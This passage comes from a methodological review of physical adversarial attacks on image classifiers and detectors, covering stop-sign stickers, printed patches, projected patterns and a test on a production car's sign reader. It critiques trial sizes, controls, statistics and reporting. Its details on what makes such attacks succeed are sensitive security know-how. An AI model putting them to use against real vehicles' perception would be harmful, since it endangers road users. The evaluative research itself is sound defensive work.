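At a steady 20 mph, the 76 m approach takes about 8.5 seconds. A phone filming at 30 frames per second records about 255 frames in that time, and keeping every tenth leaves about 25. The team also tried every fifteenth frame and saw no significant change in the success rate.

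Success rates on video were equal to, lower than or higher than those on photographs, depending on the attack. A poster over the whole stop sign succeeded in every photograph and every sampled video frame. A set of abstract stickers succeeded in every photograph but in only 84.8% of frames. The "Speed Limit 80" stickers, which targeted a classifier trained mainly on German signs, succeeded in 80% of photographs and 87.5% of frames.

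Eykholt and colleagues argue that an attack that does well in both stages is likely to work in the conditions cars commonly meet, but their evidence covers only a straight track, low speeds and a classifier that received pictures already cropped to the sign.

### The dispute of 2017

The first version of that study appeared in July 2017, the same month that Lu and colleagues argued that printed attacks posed little danger to moving cars. In earlier experiments, researchers had photographed printed images from close by, usually at one distance. Lu and colleagues reasoned that a pattern tuned for one image size would fail at other sizes. As a car approaches a sign, its camera records the sign at many sizes, so the pattern might cause errors in a few frames, and a majority vote over all the frames would correct them.

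To test this, they drove around photographing stop signs, cropped 100 of the pictures to the sign and used three standard digital attacks to hide the signs from YOLO. They printed the clean and altered signs on A4 paper and photographed the prints with a webcam from two distances. The table gives the share of prints in which YOLO detected a stop sign.

| Printed sign | 0.5 m | 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
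| Clean | 65% | 28% |
| One-step attack | 57% | 29% |
| Iterative attack | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS attack (named after its optimiser) | 34% | 33% |

Two of the attacks clearly worked at 0.5 m, and none did at 1.5 m. This fits Lu and colleagues' argument that distance weakens a pattern, but the detector also missed 72% of the clean prints at 1.5 m, which left few detections for an attack to prevent. A second set of prints partly contradicts the argument. Lu and colleagues made these patterns to fool a sign classifier, but again tested the prints on YOLO. At 0.5 m, YOLO detected 67% of the clean prints and 47% of those with the one-step attack. At 1.5 m, it detected 30% of the clean prints and 7% of the attacked ones. Lu and colleagues concluded that each pattern works best at a particular distance.

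For the road test, they fixed the webcam to the windscreen of a Lincoln MKZ and ran the detector on two frames per second while driving towards the sign. The detector rarely made a mistake. In one run, it took an altered sign for a sports ball in two frames and recognised it in all the others. Two frames per second is a low rate for this test, because a car at 20 mph moves about 4.5 m between frames. The camera could therefore miss a pattern that works only over a short range of distances.

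None of the three attacks optimised the pattern over changes in distance or angle. The trial is good evidence that such patterns do not keep working as the camera approaches, but it could not rule out a pattern that would. Lu and colleagues acknowledged this and asked whether anyone could make a pattern that works in most viewing conditions.

Athalye and colleagues and the Eykholt team soon answered with attacks that *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes as robust in the real world. The sceptics replied in October with *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). They reported that the Eykholt team's signs did not fool standard detectors, and thanked that team for sharing its data and commenting on a draft.

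Both results can be true because the two groups tested different kinds of model. Eykholt and colleagues resized their cropped pictures before classification, so the classifier always received a sign of about the same size. Resizing removes much of the change in scale that Lu and colleagues had identified as the problem, and that a detector still faces.

The disagreement over detectors was brief. In December 2017, Lu, Sibai and Fabry published *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, which describes its patterns as the first to do so. The same month, the Eykholt team reported that an improved version of its method could fool YOLO. The dispute is still useful for reading a trial, because the answer depended on how the pattern was optimised, whether the model had to find the sign itself and how many distances the test included.

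### Small prints at short range

Many trials use small prints indoors. If a print is $w$ metres wide and $d$ metres from the camera, a full-size sign of width $W$ has the same size in the image at a distance of

$$D = d \times \frac{W}{w}$$

A sign printed across the full 0.21 m width of an A4 sheet and photographed from 1.5 m looks as large as a 0.75 m sign at 1.5 × 0.75 / 0.21 = 5.4 m. Photographed from 0.5 m, it looks as large as the real sign at 1.8 m. A car travelling at 25 mph covers the distance between these two points in about a third of a second. Braking hard, at 7 m/s², it needs about 9 m to stop. An A4 trial at 0.5 to 1.5 m therefore tests only distances at which a car at that speed can no longer stop before the sign.

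The formula holds only if both pictures come from the same camera. Otherwise, the tester has to multiply the result by the ratio of the car camera's focal length to the test camera's, both in pixels. For example, a phone with a focal length of 2,500 pixels records an A4 sign at 1.5 m in as much detail as a car camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels records a real sign at about 2.1 m.

Eykholt and colleagues shortened their range for smaller objects, but not in proportion to size. They photographed a 24 cm high microwave from up to 6.1 m, where it appears as large as a 76 cm stop sign at about 19 m. For an 11 cm coffee mug they stopped at 0.8 m, where it appears as large as the sign at about 5.5 m. The success rates for the two objects therefore cover quite different ranges of image size.

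Matching the size in the image leaves several other things different:

- **Surface.** The texture of the paper and the printer's dots do not shrink with the sign.
- **Air.** Haze, rain and heat shimmer have almost no effect over 1.5 m but can blur a sign 50 m away.
- **Motion.** To reproduce a 25 mph approach to a sign at 28% of full size, the camera has to move at 28% of the speed, or 7 mph. Even then, a trolley does not shake like a car.
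- **Focus.** A car's camera focuses on distant objects, and may blur a print half a metre away.
- **Background.** A sheet of paper on a wall has little in common with a sign against trees and sky. In the trial by Lu and colleagues, YOLO found 11% of the clean signs in tightly cropped digital pictures, but 65% once the signs were on paper with a contrasting background.

### What recent trials covered

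Ji and colleagues tested the edge patches described in the previous section by printing whole signs on A4 paper and photographing them with a phone in daylight, from three distances and three angles. They first checked that all four of their classifiers recognised the matching clean prints. The patches succeeded in 78.3% of cases against the model used to make them and in 43.3% to 51.7% against the other three. All four rates correspond to whole-number counts out of 60, so the sample was probably small.

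Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, pinned printed stop signs to a white wall and filmed each one while moving the camera straight towards it from far away, instead of using fixed positions. This "drive-through" is cheap and records the sign at every image size along the way, but only from the front and against a plain background.

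They tested three network designs, each trained once on US signs and once on German signs, with a faint pattern and a more visible one. The attack's success rate ranged from 0% to 100%. Against the smallest network, the visible pattern always succeeded after US training but succeeded only 39% of the time after German training. Another network, trained on US signs, gave the false label 99.99% confidence when it received the visible pattern as a digital file, but the printed version never fooled it. After German training, the printed version fooled the same network every time. A trial on one model and one training set is therefore weak evidence about sign classifiers in general.

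*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a printed patch 24 cm square on people, with 20 trials in each of nine settings. The paper describes 1.5 m as far range for surveillance, which is hard to accept. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and an image 1,080 pixels high, a person 1.7 m tall must be about 1.6 m away to fit in the frame. A detector may miss a partly cropped person even without a patch, so each distance needs its own patch-free baseline.

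*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a study of defences, covers the widest range of conditions. The researchers photographed 30 patches at three distances, five light levels and angles from −90 to 90 degrees, taking 540 frames in all. That is 18 frames per patch, and three distances and five light levels already make 15 combinations at a single angle, so each patch can have been photographed under only a small share of the possible conditions. The light levels are numbered 1 to 5 without lux values, so another team cannot reproduce them.

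| Trial | Object | Distances | Angles | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | Full-size stop sign | 1.5–12.2 m, then a drive-by from 76 m | 0–60° | 15 photographs per attack, plus video |
| Lu and colleagues | Stop signs on A4 paper | 0.5 and 1.5 m, then a road test | Mostly head-on | 100 signs in four versions, plus video |
| Ji and colleagues | Various signs on A4 paper | 0.5, 1 and 1.5 m | 0° and ±15° | 18 photographs per sign type |
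| Pavlitska and colleagues | Stop signs on a wall | Continuous approach | Head-on | Video of each sign |
| Yan and colleagues | 24 cm patch on a person | 0.5, 1 and 1.5 m | 0° and ±30° | 20 trials per setting, 180 in all |
| Zheng and colleagues | Patches on people | 3, 6 and 9 m | −90° to 90° | 540 frames for 30 patches |

The effect of distance varied between trials. Ji and colleagues found that success fell with distance. They suspect that the small prints lost quality in the photographs, but a lack of pixels is an unlikely cause. A phone with a focal length of 2,500 pixels would record a 21 cm sign at 1.5 m as 350 pixels wide, far more than the 128 pixels their classifiers take as input. Yan and colleagues found their patch more effective at 1 and 1.5 m than at 0.5 m. Zheng and colleagues found that detection of people with patches improved with distance, from an average precision of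 about 60% to 85%. Average precision combines the share of people found with the share of detections that are correct. People without patches usually become harder to detect further away, so the improvement suggests that the patches lost much of their effect.

Results on angle are more consistent. In both pedestrian studies, patches worked best from near the front, as expected of a flat pattern on someone's chest. At 90 degrees the patch is out of the camera's view, so success rates averaged over a very wide range of angles include views in which the patch could not work. Ji and colleagues found little difference between 0 and 15 degrees, but a turn of 15 degrees makes a flat print look only 3% narrower.

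A team that cannot run a field trial can use existing photographs of physical attacks. APRICOT, published by Braunegg and colleagues in 2020, is a dataset of such attacks on object detectors. Zheng and colleagues give its size as 1,011 images of 60 patches, or about 17 per patch. Photographs like these include the effects of a real printer, light and lens. A tester can run any new detector or defence on them, but cannot change the patterns or camera positions. Zheng and colleagues also criticise APRICOT for not sorting its patches by target detector and for covering too few kinds of attack. Their own dataset has 94,000 images, but they inserted the patches digitally. To calculate an attack success rate from any such dataset, the tester also needs matching clean photographs.

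### Differences between cameras

Most of these trials used a phone or a webcam, and there is little direct evidence of how far their results apply to the camera in a car. Biton and colleagues used a phone, a stereo camera and a dash camera in the comparison of printed and digital patches described in the previous section. The overall difference averaged about 11,800 for the phone and between 15,300 and 15,600 for the other two. Repeated photographs of the unchanged scene also differed less on the phone, by about 4,900 compared with roughly 10,000 on the other two.

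These figures suggest that the phone's images were more stable, but the measure grows with the number of pixels, so it only allows a fair comparison between images of the same size. It also doesn't measure whether a patch that works on one camera works on another.

Another experiment in the same study comes closer to answering that question. Biton and colleagues projected a patch onto a model car and measured YOLOv3's confidence that it was a car. The confidence was 0.16 with one lens of the stereo camera and 0.59 when they took the higher of the scores from both lenses. For a cup, it rose from 0.15 to 0.53. Taking the higher score always makes an attack harder, but the size of the gap suggests that even a small change of viewpoint can matter.

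The safest choice is to use the camera of the system under test, with its usual resolution and processing. If that is impossible, taking photos at a few positions with two different cameras shows whether the result depends on the camera. *Testing complete vehicles* covers trials that use only the car's own camera and software.

### Changing the pattern on a screen

Printing every pattern is slow, and each new print has to go in exactly the same place as the last. Showing the patterns on a screen avoids both problems. Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, put a flat screen in front of life-size cardboard figures of six celebrities in a laboratory with controlled lighting. The figures' poses and clothes are fixed, so the tester can change only the pattern.

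They filmed the figures from 2 to 9 m, at up to 45 degrees to either side and up to 20 degrees above and below. For each frame they recorded the detector's highest score for a person, then averaged the scores for each pattern. They also tested a black screen, to measure how much scores fall when an object covers part of the body, and a screen of random noise, to check whether any busy pattern would do the same.

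The trial compared patches made of large areas of uniform colour with an older, more finely detailed patch. The new patches did better at most distances and angles. All the optimised patches tended to become less effective with distance, but with large jumps both up and down. The team had expected them to work best head-on and steadily worse towards the sides, and the results only roughly matched this. The jumps appeared even with fixed figures and controlled light, which is a strong reason not to rely on one photograph per position.

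A flat cardboard figure turned by 45 degrees is only 71% as wide in the picture, while a real person narrows less because they have depth. The baselines help account for this if the tester repeats them at every angle. In less controlled trials with real people, the patches hid the wearer only some of the time. The team also ran physical tests of the patches on models other than the one used to make them, but considered the results too poor to report.

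### Projecting the pattern

A projector can put a new pattern on the object itself, so the patch can be optimised in the real scene. Biton and colleagues built a system that projects a patch, photographs the object, runs the detector, adjusts the patch and repeats. Each adjustment accounts for the actual surface, light and camera. With a single lens and YOLOv3 as the target detector, this method reduced the confidence for a 30 cm stop sign to zero, while a digitally optimised sticker left it at 1.00.

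The comparison favours the projector, whose light also spills onto the surroundings. By the team's overall pixel measure, the projected patches changed the picture about four times as much as the stickers did. Projecting a noise pattern of the same size and brightness as the patches would show how much of the effect comes from the extra light alone. Bagley and colleagues used a noise screen for the same purpose.

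To find out which conditions matter, Biton and colleagues ran the process 81 times on a model car 33 cm long, once for each combination of three projectors, three light levels, three distances and three angles. They measured how far the detector's confidence fell compared with the clean car.

| Condition | Median fall in confidence | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Distance: 0.5, 1 and 1.5 m | 0.7%, 15.9% and 76.5% | about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
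| Projector: 1,800, 3,000 and 6,000 lumens | 6.7%, 9.2% and 29.6% | 0.09 |
| Angle: −20°, 0° and 20° | 10.5%, 45.5% and 6.3% | 0.11 |
| Room light: 100, 200 and 400 lux | 12.7%, 10.6% and 8.9% | 0.33 |

The attack grew much stronger with distance, but beyond 1.5 m the detector could not find the car even without a patch. At 1.5 m the detector was probably already close to its limit, where a small disturbance can make it fail. The system also optimised a new patch in every run, so the 81 results show the conditions in which it can find a working patch, not the range of conditions in which any one patch works.

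Biton and colleagues conclude that the method is robust to changes in lighting, but their data support this only for indoor light. Wang and colleagues tested production cars on sunny afternoons at 25,000 to 30,000 lux, more than 60 times the brightest setting Biton and colleagues used. A 6,000-lumen projector spreading its light over one square metre adds 6,000 lux, less than a quarter of that sunlight. Biton and colleagues did run an outdoor test, in which confidence fell from 0.95 to zero for a parked car and from 0.95 to 0.39 for a stop sign. The scores fluctuated from one step to the next instead of falling steadily.

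The colour of the surface matters too, because a projector can only add light. On white, light grey and yellow cups, the projected patch reduced the detector's confidence to zero. On green, orange and blue cups, it reduced confidence by 78%, 46% and 45%. A red sign absorbs most green and blue light, so a projector cannot show every colour on it. The method also needs a clear line of sight and a solid object that stays still, which rules out most tests with moving objects.

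### What a display changes

A screen can show more saturated colours than a printer, so Bagley and colleagues did not need the non-printability score and left it out. A pattern that works on a screen may depend on colours the tester's printer cannot reproduce. Screens are therefore suited to comparing patterns, but the best patterns still need a printed test. Restricting the screen to the printer's measured colours makes the displayed pattern more like the printed one.

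Paper reflects the light around it, while a screen emits its own and does not become brighter when the room does. White paper that reflects 80% of the light has a luminance of about 100 candelas per square metre under laboratory lighting of 400 lux and about 6,400 in sunlight of 25,000 lux. A typical monitor set to 400 candelas per square metre is therefore four times as bright as the paper in the laboratory and one-sixteenth as bright as the paper in the sun. Indoors, the tester can lower the screen's brightness until a white area matches a sheet of white paper beside it. Outdoors, an ordinary screen is too dark to match the paper, and its surface may reflect the sky.

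Many screens control their brightness by flickering, and some projectors show red, green and blue one after another, too fast for the eye to notice. A camera with a short exposure may catch only part of the cycle, which leaves dark bands or false colours in the picture. Photographing a plain grey screen reveals the problem immediately, and an exposure that lasts one or more complete cycles usually removes it.

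The pixel grids of the screen and the camera can also interfere and produce moiré, a pattern of wavy stripes that appears only in the captured image. It is usually strongest when one camera pixel covers about one screen pixel. On a 55-inch screen with 3,840 pixels across, each pixel is about 0.32 mm wide, so this happens at 0.32 m with the 1,000-pixel lens. At 2 m, each camera pixel covers about six screen pixels, and the stripes mostly average out. With a phone whose focal length is 2,500 pixels, the moiré is usually strongest at 0.8 m, which is within the range of many indoor trials.

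## What a small physical trial can and cannot show

A typical physical trial produces a few dozen photographs or a few minutes of video. A tester might use them to make any of three claims, each of which needs different evidence: that an attack can work, that it works at a certain rate, or that it also works on other signs, cameras and models.

One clear success is nearly enough to show that an attack can work. Because detectors also make ordinary mistakes, the victim model has to recognise both the clean object and the size-matched control from the same position, and its error on the attacked object has to recur when the tester repeats the photograph. Estimating a success rate requires a known number of independent trials, with every failed attack counted. Claiming that the attack works in other places requires trials in several places, not just more photographs from one.

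*REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2022) argues that small physical tests serve only as a proof of concept. The samples are usually too small for statistical conclusions, and differences in angle, light, distance and sometimes printer make it impossible to compare results across papers.

### Bounds for a short run of trials

Suppose that a patch has a true success rate $p$ and that the trials are independent. The probability that all $n$ trials fail is $(1-p)^n$. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability drops to 5%:

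$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If the true rate were any higher, $n$ failures in a row would happen less than one time in 20. The same reasoning gives a lower bound of $0.05^{1/n}$ on the true rate when every trial succeeds.

| Trials | If none succeed, the true rate could be as high as | If all succeed, the true rate could be as low as |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 37% |
| 10 | 25.9% | 74.1% |
| 21 | 13.3% | 86.7% |
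| 59 | just under 5% | just over 95% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 97.0% |

Three trials with the same result, whether success or failure, therefore don't show whether a patch works more than half the time. The upper bound on the success rate falls below 5% only after 59 failures with no successes. When every trial fails and there are more than about 20 of them, the upper bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials.

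For trials with both successes and failures, the general form of the same calculation is the Clopper–Pearson interval, which most statistics software includes. A classifier read a stop sign with graffiti-like stickers as "Speed Limit 45" from 10 of 15 positions, which gives a two-sided 95% interval of 38% to 88% for the attack's success rate.

Even that interval assumes that the 15 positions are a random sample of the views a car would have, but the researchers chose them. A grid with more close-up positions would give a higher success rate for any patch that works best close up. Reporting the result for each position is more informative than reporting a single average.

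### Why video frames are not separate trials

Two neighbouring frames of a video show the same print, in the same light, from almost the same place. If the patch works in one of them, it will probably work in the other, so the second frame adds little information. For passes of equal length, the effective sample size is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $N$ is the total number of frames, $m$ the number of frames in each pass and $\rho$ the correlation between the outcomes of two frames from the same pass. If a patch always succeeds throughout a pass or fails throughout it, $\rho$ is 1 and each pass counts as one trial. If the pass has no influence on the outcome, $\rho$ is 0 and every frame counts.

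For ten passes of 54 frames each with a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives an effective sample size of 540 / (1 + 53 × 0.5), or about 20. Doubling the frame rate would produce 1,080 frames but leave the effective sample size at about 20. Ten more passes would double it to about 39.

The difference between the number of frames and the effective number of trials matters most when a patch never works. Zero successes in 540 independent trials would put the upper bound on the success rate at 0.6%, while zero in 20 effective trials would put it at about 14%. But if every frame fails, the tester cannot estimate the correlation between frames, because the results do not vary. The cautious choice is then to count each pass as one trial, and zero successes in ten passes put the upper bound at 25.9%.

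The formula also treats any two frames from a pass as equally similar, although neighbouring frames are more alike than distant ones. When there have been some successes, a bootstrap by pass avoids this assumption:

1. Draw ten passes at random from the ten recorded, allowing the same pass to come up more than once.
2. Take all the frames from the drawn passes and calculate the attack success rate (ASR).
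3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Use the range that contains the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

If the trial covered several signs or vehicles, the tester should resample whole signs or vehicles instead, each with all its passes. Shrestha and colleagues did this for their simulated tests because repeated views of one parked vehicle are not independent. Their 2,534 test views showed only three vehicles. A resample consists entirely of one particular vehicle 1 time in 27 (3.7%), which is more than the 2.5% that a 95% interval cuts off at each end. The interval can therefore exclude zero only if the effect appears on all three vehicles.

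A bootstrap interval from three vehicles can be too narrow to show how the patch would do on other vehicles, although Shrestha and colleagues call such intervals conservative. The interval cannot extend beyond the best and worst results of the three. If someone picks three vehicles at random from a large fleet, the fleet's median result lies outside the range of their results one time in four. If every attempt fails, the bootstrap interval is 0% to 0%, so the trial needs the exact bound instead.

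### What size-matched controls reveal

Shrestha and colleagues used an unoptimised cargo marking as a size-matched control on the same rendered vehicles. They report that this marking accounts for between half and nine tenths of the raw attack success against detectors. Their results for the printable-colour patch, which come from one optimisation run, show how much that share varies.

| Victim | ASR with patch | ASR with control | Difference (points) | Control as a share of raw ASR |
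|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 5.1% | 3.4% | 1.7 | 67% |
| Faster R-CNN | 2.9% | 1.1% | 1.8 | 38% |
| FCOS | 5.3% | 4.9% | 0.4 | 92% |
| YOLOv8n | 4.1% | 3.7% | 0.5 | 90% |
| CLIPSeg, "a car" | 43.3% | 32.6% | 10.6 | 75% |
| SegFormer-B0 | 12.7% | 0.1% | 12.7 | about 1% |

The differences come from unrounded figures. Faster R-CNN falls below the stated range, at a little over a third.

The choice of control can matter as much as having one. Against SegFormer-B0, the patch succeeded in 12.7% of cases, a plain grey square of the same size in 8.2%, and the cargo marking almost never. Compared with the marking, the patch's optimised pattern seems to account for nearly all of its success, but compared with the square it adds only 4.5 points. It is therefore worth using at least two controls, one plain and one with an ordinary pattern, and subtracting the higher of their success rates from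 the patch's.

Woo and Lee ran digital tests with random patterns as controls. Their YOLOv3 detector had an average precision of 56.2% on clean aerial images of cars. A random patch on the roof reduced this to 20.0% and an optimised one to 6.0%, so the loss from the random patch was 72% as large as the loss from the optimised one. Woo and Lee nevertheless attribute the loss mainly to the optimised patterns. Their other measure supports this better, since the random roof patch lowered the detector's confidence by 29% and the optimised one by 73%.

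In the digital tests by Bagley and colleagues, by contrast, a random patch reduced the average precision of person detection only from 100% to 92%, while the optimised patches reduced it to between 16% and 45%. A tester cannot know how large a control's effect is without measuring it.

In a physical trial, the informative positions are those where only the patch or only the control fools the model. If the pattern made no difference, the two cases would be equally likely. Five independent positions of this kind would then all favor the patch with a probability of 1 in 32, or about 3%. For four positions the probability is about 6%, so a trial needs at least five to meet the usual 5% threshold, even for the simple claim that the pattern matters.

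### The decal study's physical test

Shrestha and colleagues photographed their printed decal on two die-cast model vehicles, indoors and on a driveway, under three kinds of lighting. They took 24 pairs of photographs, each with one photograph with the decal and one without, from the same camera pose. They then ran RetinaNet, one of the two models they had used to make the patch, on the photographs.

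To compare the photographs with their simulation, they calculated the altitude from which a full-size vehicle would look as large as the one photographed. In 21 pairs, this altitude fell within the simulated range of 19 to 63 m. The detector found the vehicle in all 21 pairs, both with and without the decal, so the one-sided 95% upper bound on the decal's success rate is 13.3%.

The simulated success rate for near-vertical views was 12.1%. If the printed decal worked equally often, 21 independent trials would all fail about one time in 15, which is too often to rule out that rate at the 95% level. Shrestha and colleagues therefore say that they did not detect any transfer from simulation to print, without claiming that there was none.

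Their bound is probably too low because the 21 pairs come from only seven camera poses, which they treat as the independent units when they analyse changes in confidence. Zero successes in seven trials is consistent with a success rate of up to 34.8%. The trial is also too small to rule out the 5.1% rate that RetinaNet showed over all simulated views. Doing so would take 58 independent failures.

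The decal succeeded once, in one of the three pairs outside the simulated altitude range. These pairs were the closest photographs of one of the vehicles, equivalent to an altitude of less than 19 m. The detector found the clean vehicle in two of them, and in one of those the decal lowered the vehicle's score from 0.570 to 0.356, below the detection threshold of 0.5. Shrestha and colleagues say they excluded this pair because of its altitude, not its result. The success is plausible, because their simulated patch also worked best at low altitude. But the physical pairs had no control decal, so an ordinary sticker might have had the same effect. Counting all 23 pairs in which the detector found the clean vehicle gives one success and an upper bound of about 19% on the success rate.

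An analysis of the detector's scores could also have been misleading. The decal lowered confidence by 0.024 on average, and the 95% interval, from 0.001 to 0.067, excludes zero. However, nearly all of this came from one pose, where confidence fell by 0.150. In the other six, the average fall was 0.003 and confidence changed by 0.011 at most. Leaving out each pose, sign or pass in turn is a quick way to find such cases.

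The trial could not test segmentation because SegFormer-B0 marked the clean vehicle accurately enough in only 5 of the 24 photographs. The attack's success rate against that model is therefore reported as undefined instead of zero. Running the model on a few clean photographs before the session would have revealed the problem in time to change the setup.

By the formula alone, 24 independent failures would have ruled out the simulated rate of 12.1%. Shrestha and colleagues recommend about 100 usable pairs from a fixed rig. The larger number is sensible because a trial of 24 pairs gives a clear answer only if every pair fails, and because photographs from the same pose repeat some of the same information.

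### Two drone trials with opposite conclusions

Other teams have tested attacks on full-size vehicles seen from the air, and their results look contradictory. Hartnett and colleagues put printed patches on a Jeep's roof and on the ground along its route. In 22 drone videos, they found no frame in which a patch worked as intended. They conclude that such attacks do not seem to pose an immediate threat to safety-critical systems.

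They checked several possible reasons for the failure:

- The prints themselves were not the problem, because close-up phone photographs of them still caused many false detections. A photograph of a white wall caused none.
- The desert scenery was not the problem either, because patches inserted digitally into the drone images worked.
- Size is the most likely explanation. In a digital test, shrinking either the patch or the image to 89.5% of its original size removed the effect completely.

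One of the patches was printed at one-fortieth of the size it corresponded to in the satellite images used to make it. The digital patch was 160 pixels wide and the images covered 0.3 m per pixel, so it corresponded to an object 48 m across. The print was 1.2 m across. Most of the footage came from an altitude of about 120 m, where a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels would record the print as only 10 pixels wide.

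Hartnett and colleagues used expectation over transformation (EOT) for only one patch. They varied its size by a factor of 0.5 to 2, which did not help, but the intended and printed sizes differed by a factor of 40. The trial is therefore good evidence that a patch made without regard to its final size will fail, but weak evidence about a patch designed for the drone's actual view.

The number of trials was also small. The 22 videos all showed the same Jeep on the same property, and some showed it without a patch. Even if every video had included a patch, zero successes in 22 would be consistent with a true success rate of up to 12.7%. Hartnett and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to prove a negative.

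Woo and Lee conclude nearly the opposite, that printed patches can seriously weaken an aerial detector. But their physical results have the same scores and total numbers of frames as those in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021), which they cite in the results table, so the two papers provide only one physical trial.

Du and colleagues filmed three cars at two sites, a side street from about 40 m up and a car park from about 60 m. They divided the detector's average confidence with a patch by its average confidence without one. A ratio of 1 means the patch had no effect, and a lower ratio means a stronger attack. The table shows their results for parked cars in sunlight.

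| Car | Roof patch, side street | Strips on the ground, side street | Roof patch, car park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| White | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

In Woo and Lee's digital test, strips around the car lowered confidence by 86% and a roof patch by 73%, but in the street the roof patch worked better on both cars. Woo and Lee suggest that the strips depend on exact placement relative to the car, while a roof patch moves with it. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

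The roof patch's digital and physical results were nearly the same in the side street, where the print lowered the detector's confidence by 66% to 80%. They differed more in the car park, where the patch lowered confidence by 88% in Du and colleagues' digital test, but the print lowered it by 49% on the grey car, 25% on the white one and 79% on a blue one. The detector's confidence was lower for the blue car than for the others even without a patch.

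Du and colleagues did not test a printed control pattern. In their digital test, a random pattern on the roof lowered confidence by 51% in the car park, more than the optimised print did for the grey or white car. The comparison is rough because the two tests average confidence differently. Still, optimising the pattern may have contributed nothing to two of the three physical results from the car park.

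The data in this trial are also clustered. The 7,351 frames, at 25 per second, amount to less than five minutes of video, and the clean baseline for the side street comes from 526 frames, or 21 seconds. A claim about cars in general would rest on a sample of three cars.

Shrestha and colleagues cite both Hartnett and colleagues and Woo and Lee as consistent with their own null result. Hartnett and colleagues' findings are consistent with it, but Woo and Lee reported prints that lowered the detector's confidence in every setting. Together, the trials show that a digital result is a poor guide to how well the print will work, but they are too small and too different from one another to establish how much digital and physical results usually differ.

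### From one site to others

The formula for repeated successes also applies to places, printers, cameras and models. If an attack works at one randomly chosen site, the lower bound on the share of sites where it would work is 5%. Success at two sites out of two raises the bound to 22%, and at five out of five to 55%. Taking more photographs at the first site does not change the bound.

Most trials vary only one or two of these things. A team may film ten passes with one print, on one sign, on one dry afternoon, with one phone, and run one model on the recording. The ten passes repeat a single setup, so the trial includes only one example each of a print, sign, day, phone and model. Results can change a lot at a second site. The white car's remaining confidence rose from 29% of the clean level in the side street to 75% in the car park, but Du and colleagues also changed the altitude and used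 a separately optimised patch, so their data cannot show which change was responsible.

Results also vary from one target system to another. Attacks with an average success rate of 51.6% in their original papers succeeded in only 2 of 30 combinations when Wang and colleagues tried them on production cars.

With a limited budget, taking fewer photographs in more varied conditions is usually better. Two passes at each of five sites give a better measure of an attack's general reliability than ten passes at one site, but a less precise success rate for any single site. Changing one condition at a time helps to show which one matters. A finite set of photographs still covers only some of the conditions that matter. According to *AdvScene*, the success of a fixed patch depends on the camera's path, the target's pose, the distance and the surroundings.

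### Selective reporting

Bagley and colleagues complain that published studies often present "isolated success cases", which do not show how far a patch's limitations extend. Their own paper similarly leaves out their poor physical results on other models, though they mention the omission. Readers usually cannot know how many failures a team left out.

Choosing the best of several patches can make a weak one look reliable. Suppose a team prints ten patterns, each with a true success rate of 30%, and tries each one three times. There is a 24% chance that at least one succeeds all three times. If the team publishes only that pattern, the lower bound of 37% is wrong, because the calculation assumes that nobody selected the pattern for its results. The same problem arises if a tester stops filming after the first success or decides which distances count after seeing the outcomes.

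The remedy is to use one session to choose the pattern and another to measure it. Before the second session, the tester should write down the positions, the number of passes, the detection threshold and the criteria for excluding photographs.

### What a trial report should state

Besides the details of the print listed earlier, a report on a physical trial should give:

- **The claim.** Whether the trial is meant to show that the attack can work, to measure a rate or to test it in new conditions, and whether the team settled this beforehand.
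- **The victim.** The exact model and version, the confidence threshold, the rule for matching a detection to the object, and whether the team used the same model to make the patch.
- **The conditions.** The site, date, weather and light in lux, the camera and its settings, and every distance and angle.
- **The number of independent units.** How many prints, signs or vehicles, sites, days and passes there were, as well as how many photographs or frames.
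- **The counts.** How often the victim recognised the clean object, and in how many of those cases it failed with the patch and with each control. Percentages alone hide the sample size.
- **The uncertainty.** The interval or bound, and whether the calculation treats frames, passes or objects as independent.
- **The exclusions.** Every photograph left out, with the reason and the result.
- **The failures.** All the patterns, models and sites the team tried, including those that did not work.
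- **The recordings.** The uncut video and the model's output for each frame, so that others can apply a different threshold or run a newer model.

A result might then read: "We drove past one sign at one site in dry daylight, 20 times in each condition. The detector detected the clean sign on every pass, but missed it on 2 passes with a grey control and on 11 with the patch." A reader can calculate the miss rates and their uncertainty from these numbers, and see that they come from a single sign.

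## Testing complete vehicles

A car acts on a series of frames, so an error in one frame may not affect what the car does. Once the system is tracking a sign, it may store the sign, compare it with a map, or wait until the car reaches the sign before displaying it. If the system controls the car's speed, it also has to determine when to brake. An error has to persist through all of these steps to change the car's behavior. A trial that runs a model on recorded video leaves these steps out.

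### The first production car

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues at Harman International, a supplier of car electronics, describe what they believe to be the first successful attack on a commercial sign reader. They chose speed limit signs because most commercial systems at the time could not read any others.

The team had no access to the car's software, so they made altered signs with their own classifiers and at first expected fewer than 5% to work on the car. To avoid printing hundreds of signs, they showed about 1,500 candidates on a television and photographed them from 7 to 15 m, at up to 45 degrees to either side. They ran the photographs through a separate classifier because the car's own sign reader works only while the car is moving. About 100 signs fooled this classifier from more than 90% of the positions where it read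 the unaltered sign correctly. The team then picked a smaller set by hand and printed it at full size.

They placed these signs and some clean ones around a test track in the Negev desert and drove several laps at 30 to 70 km/h. Instead of watching the dashboard, they recorded the sign reader's output from the CAN bus, the network that connects a car's electronic units. The car reacted to the altered signs in four ways:

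| Reaction | How the team scored the attack |
|---|---|
| Reported the true speed limit | Failure |
| Reported the attackers' speed limit | Success |
| Reported nothing | Failure |
| Froze for about a minute | Success |

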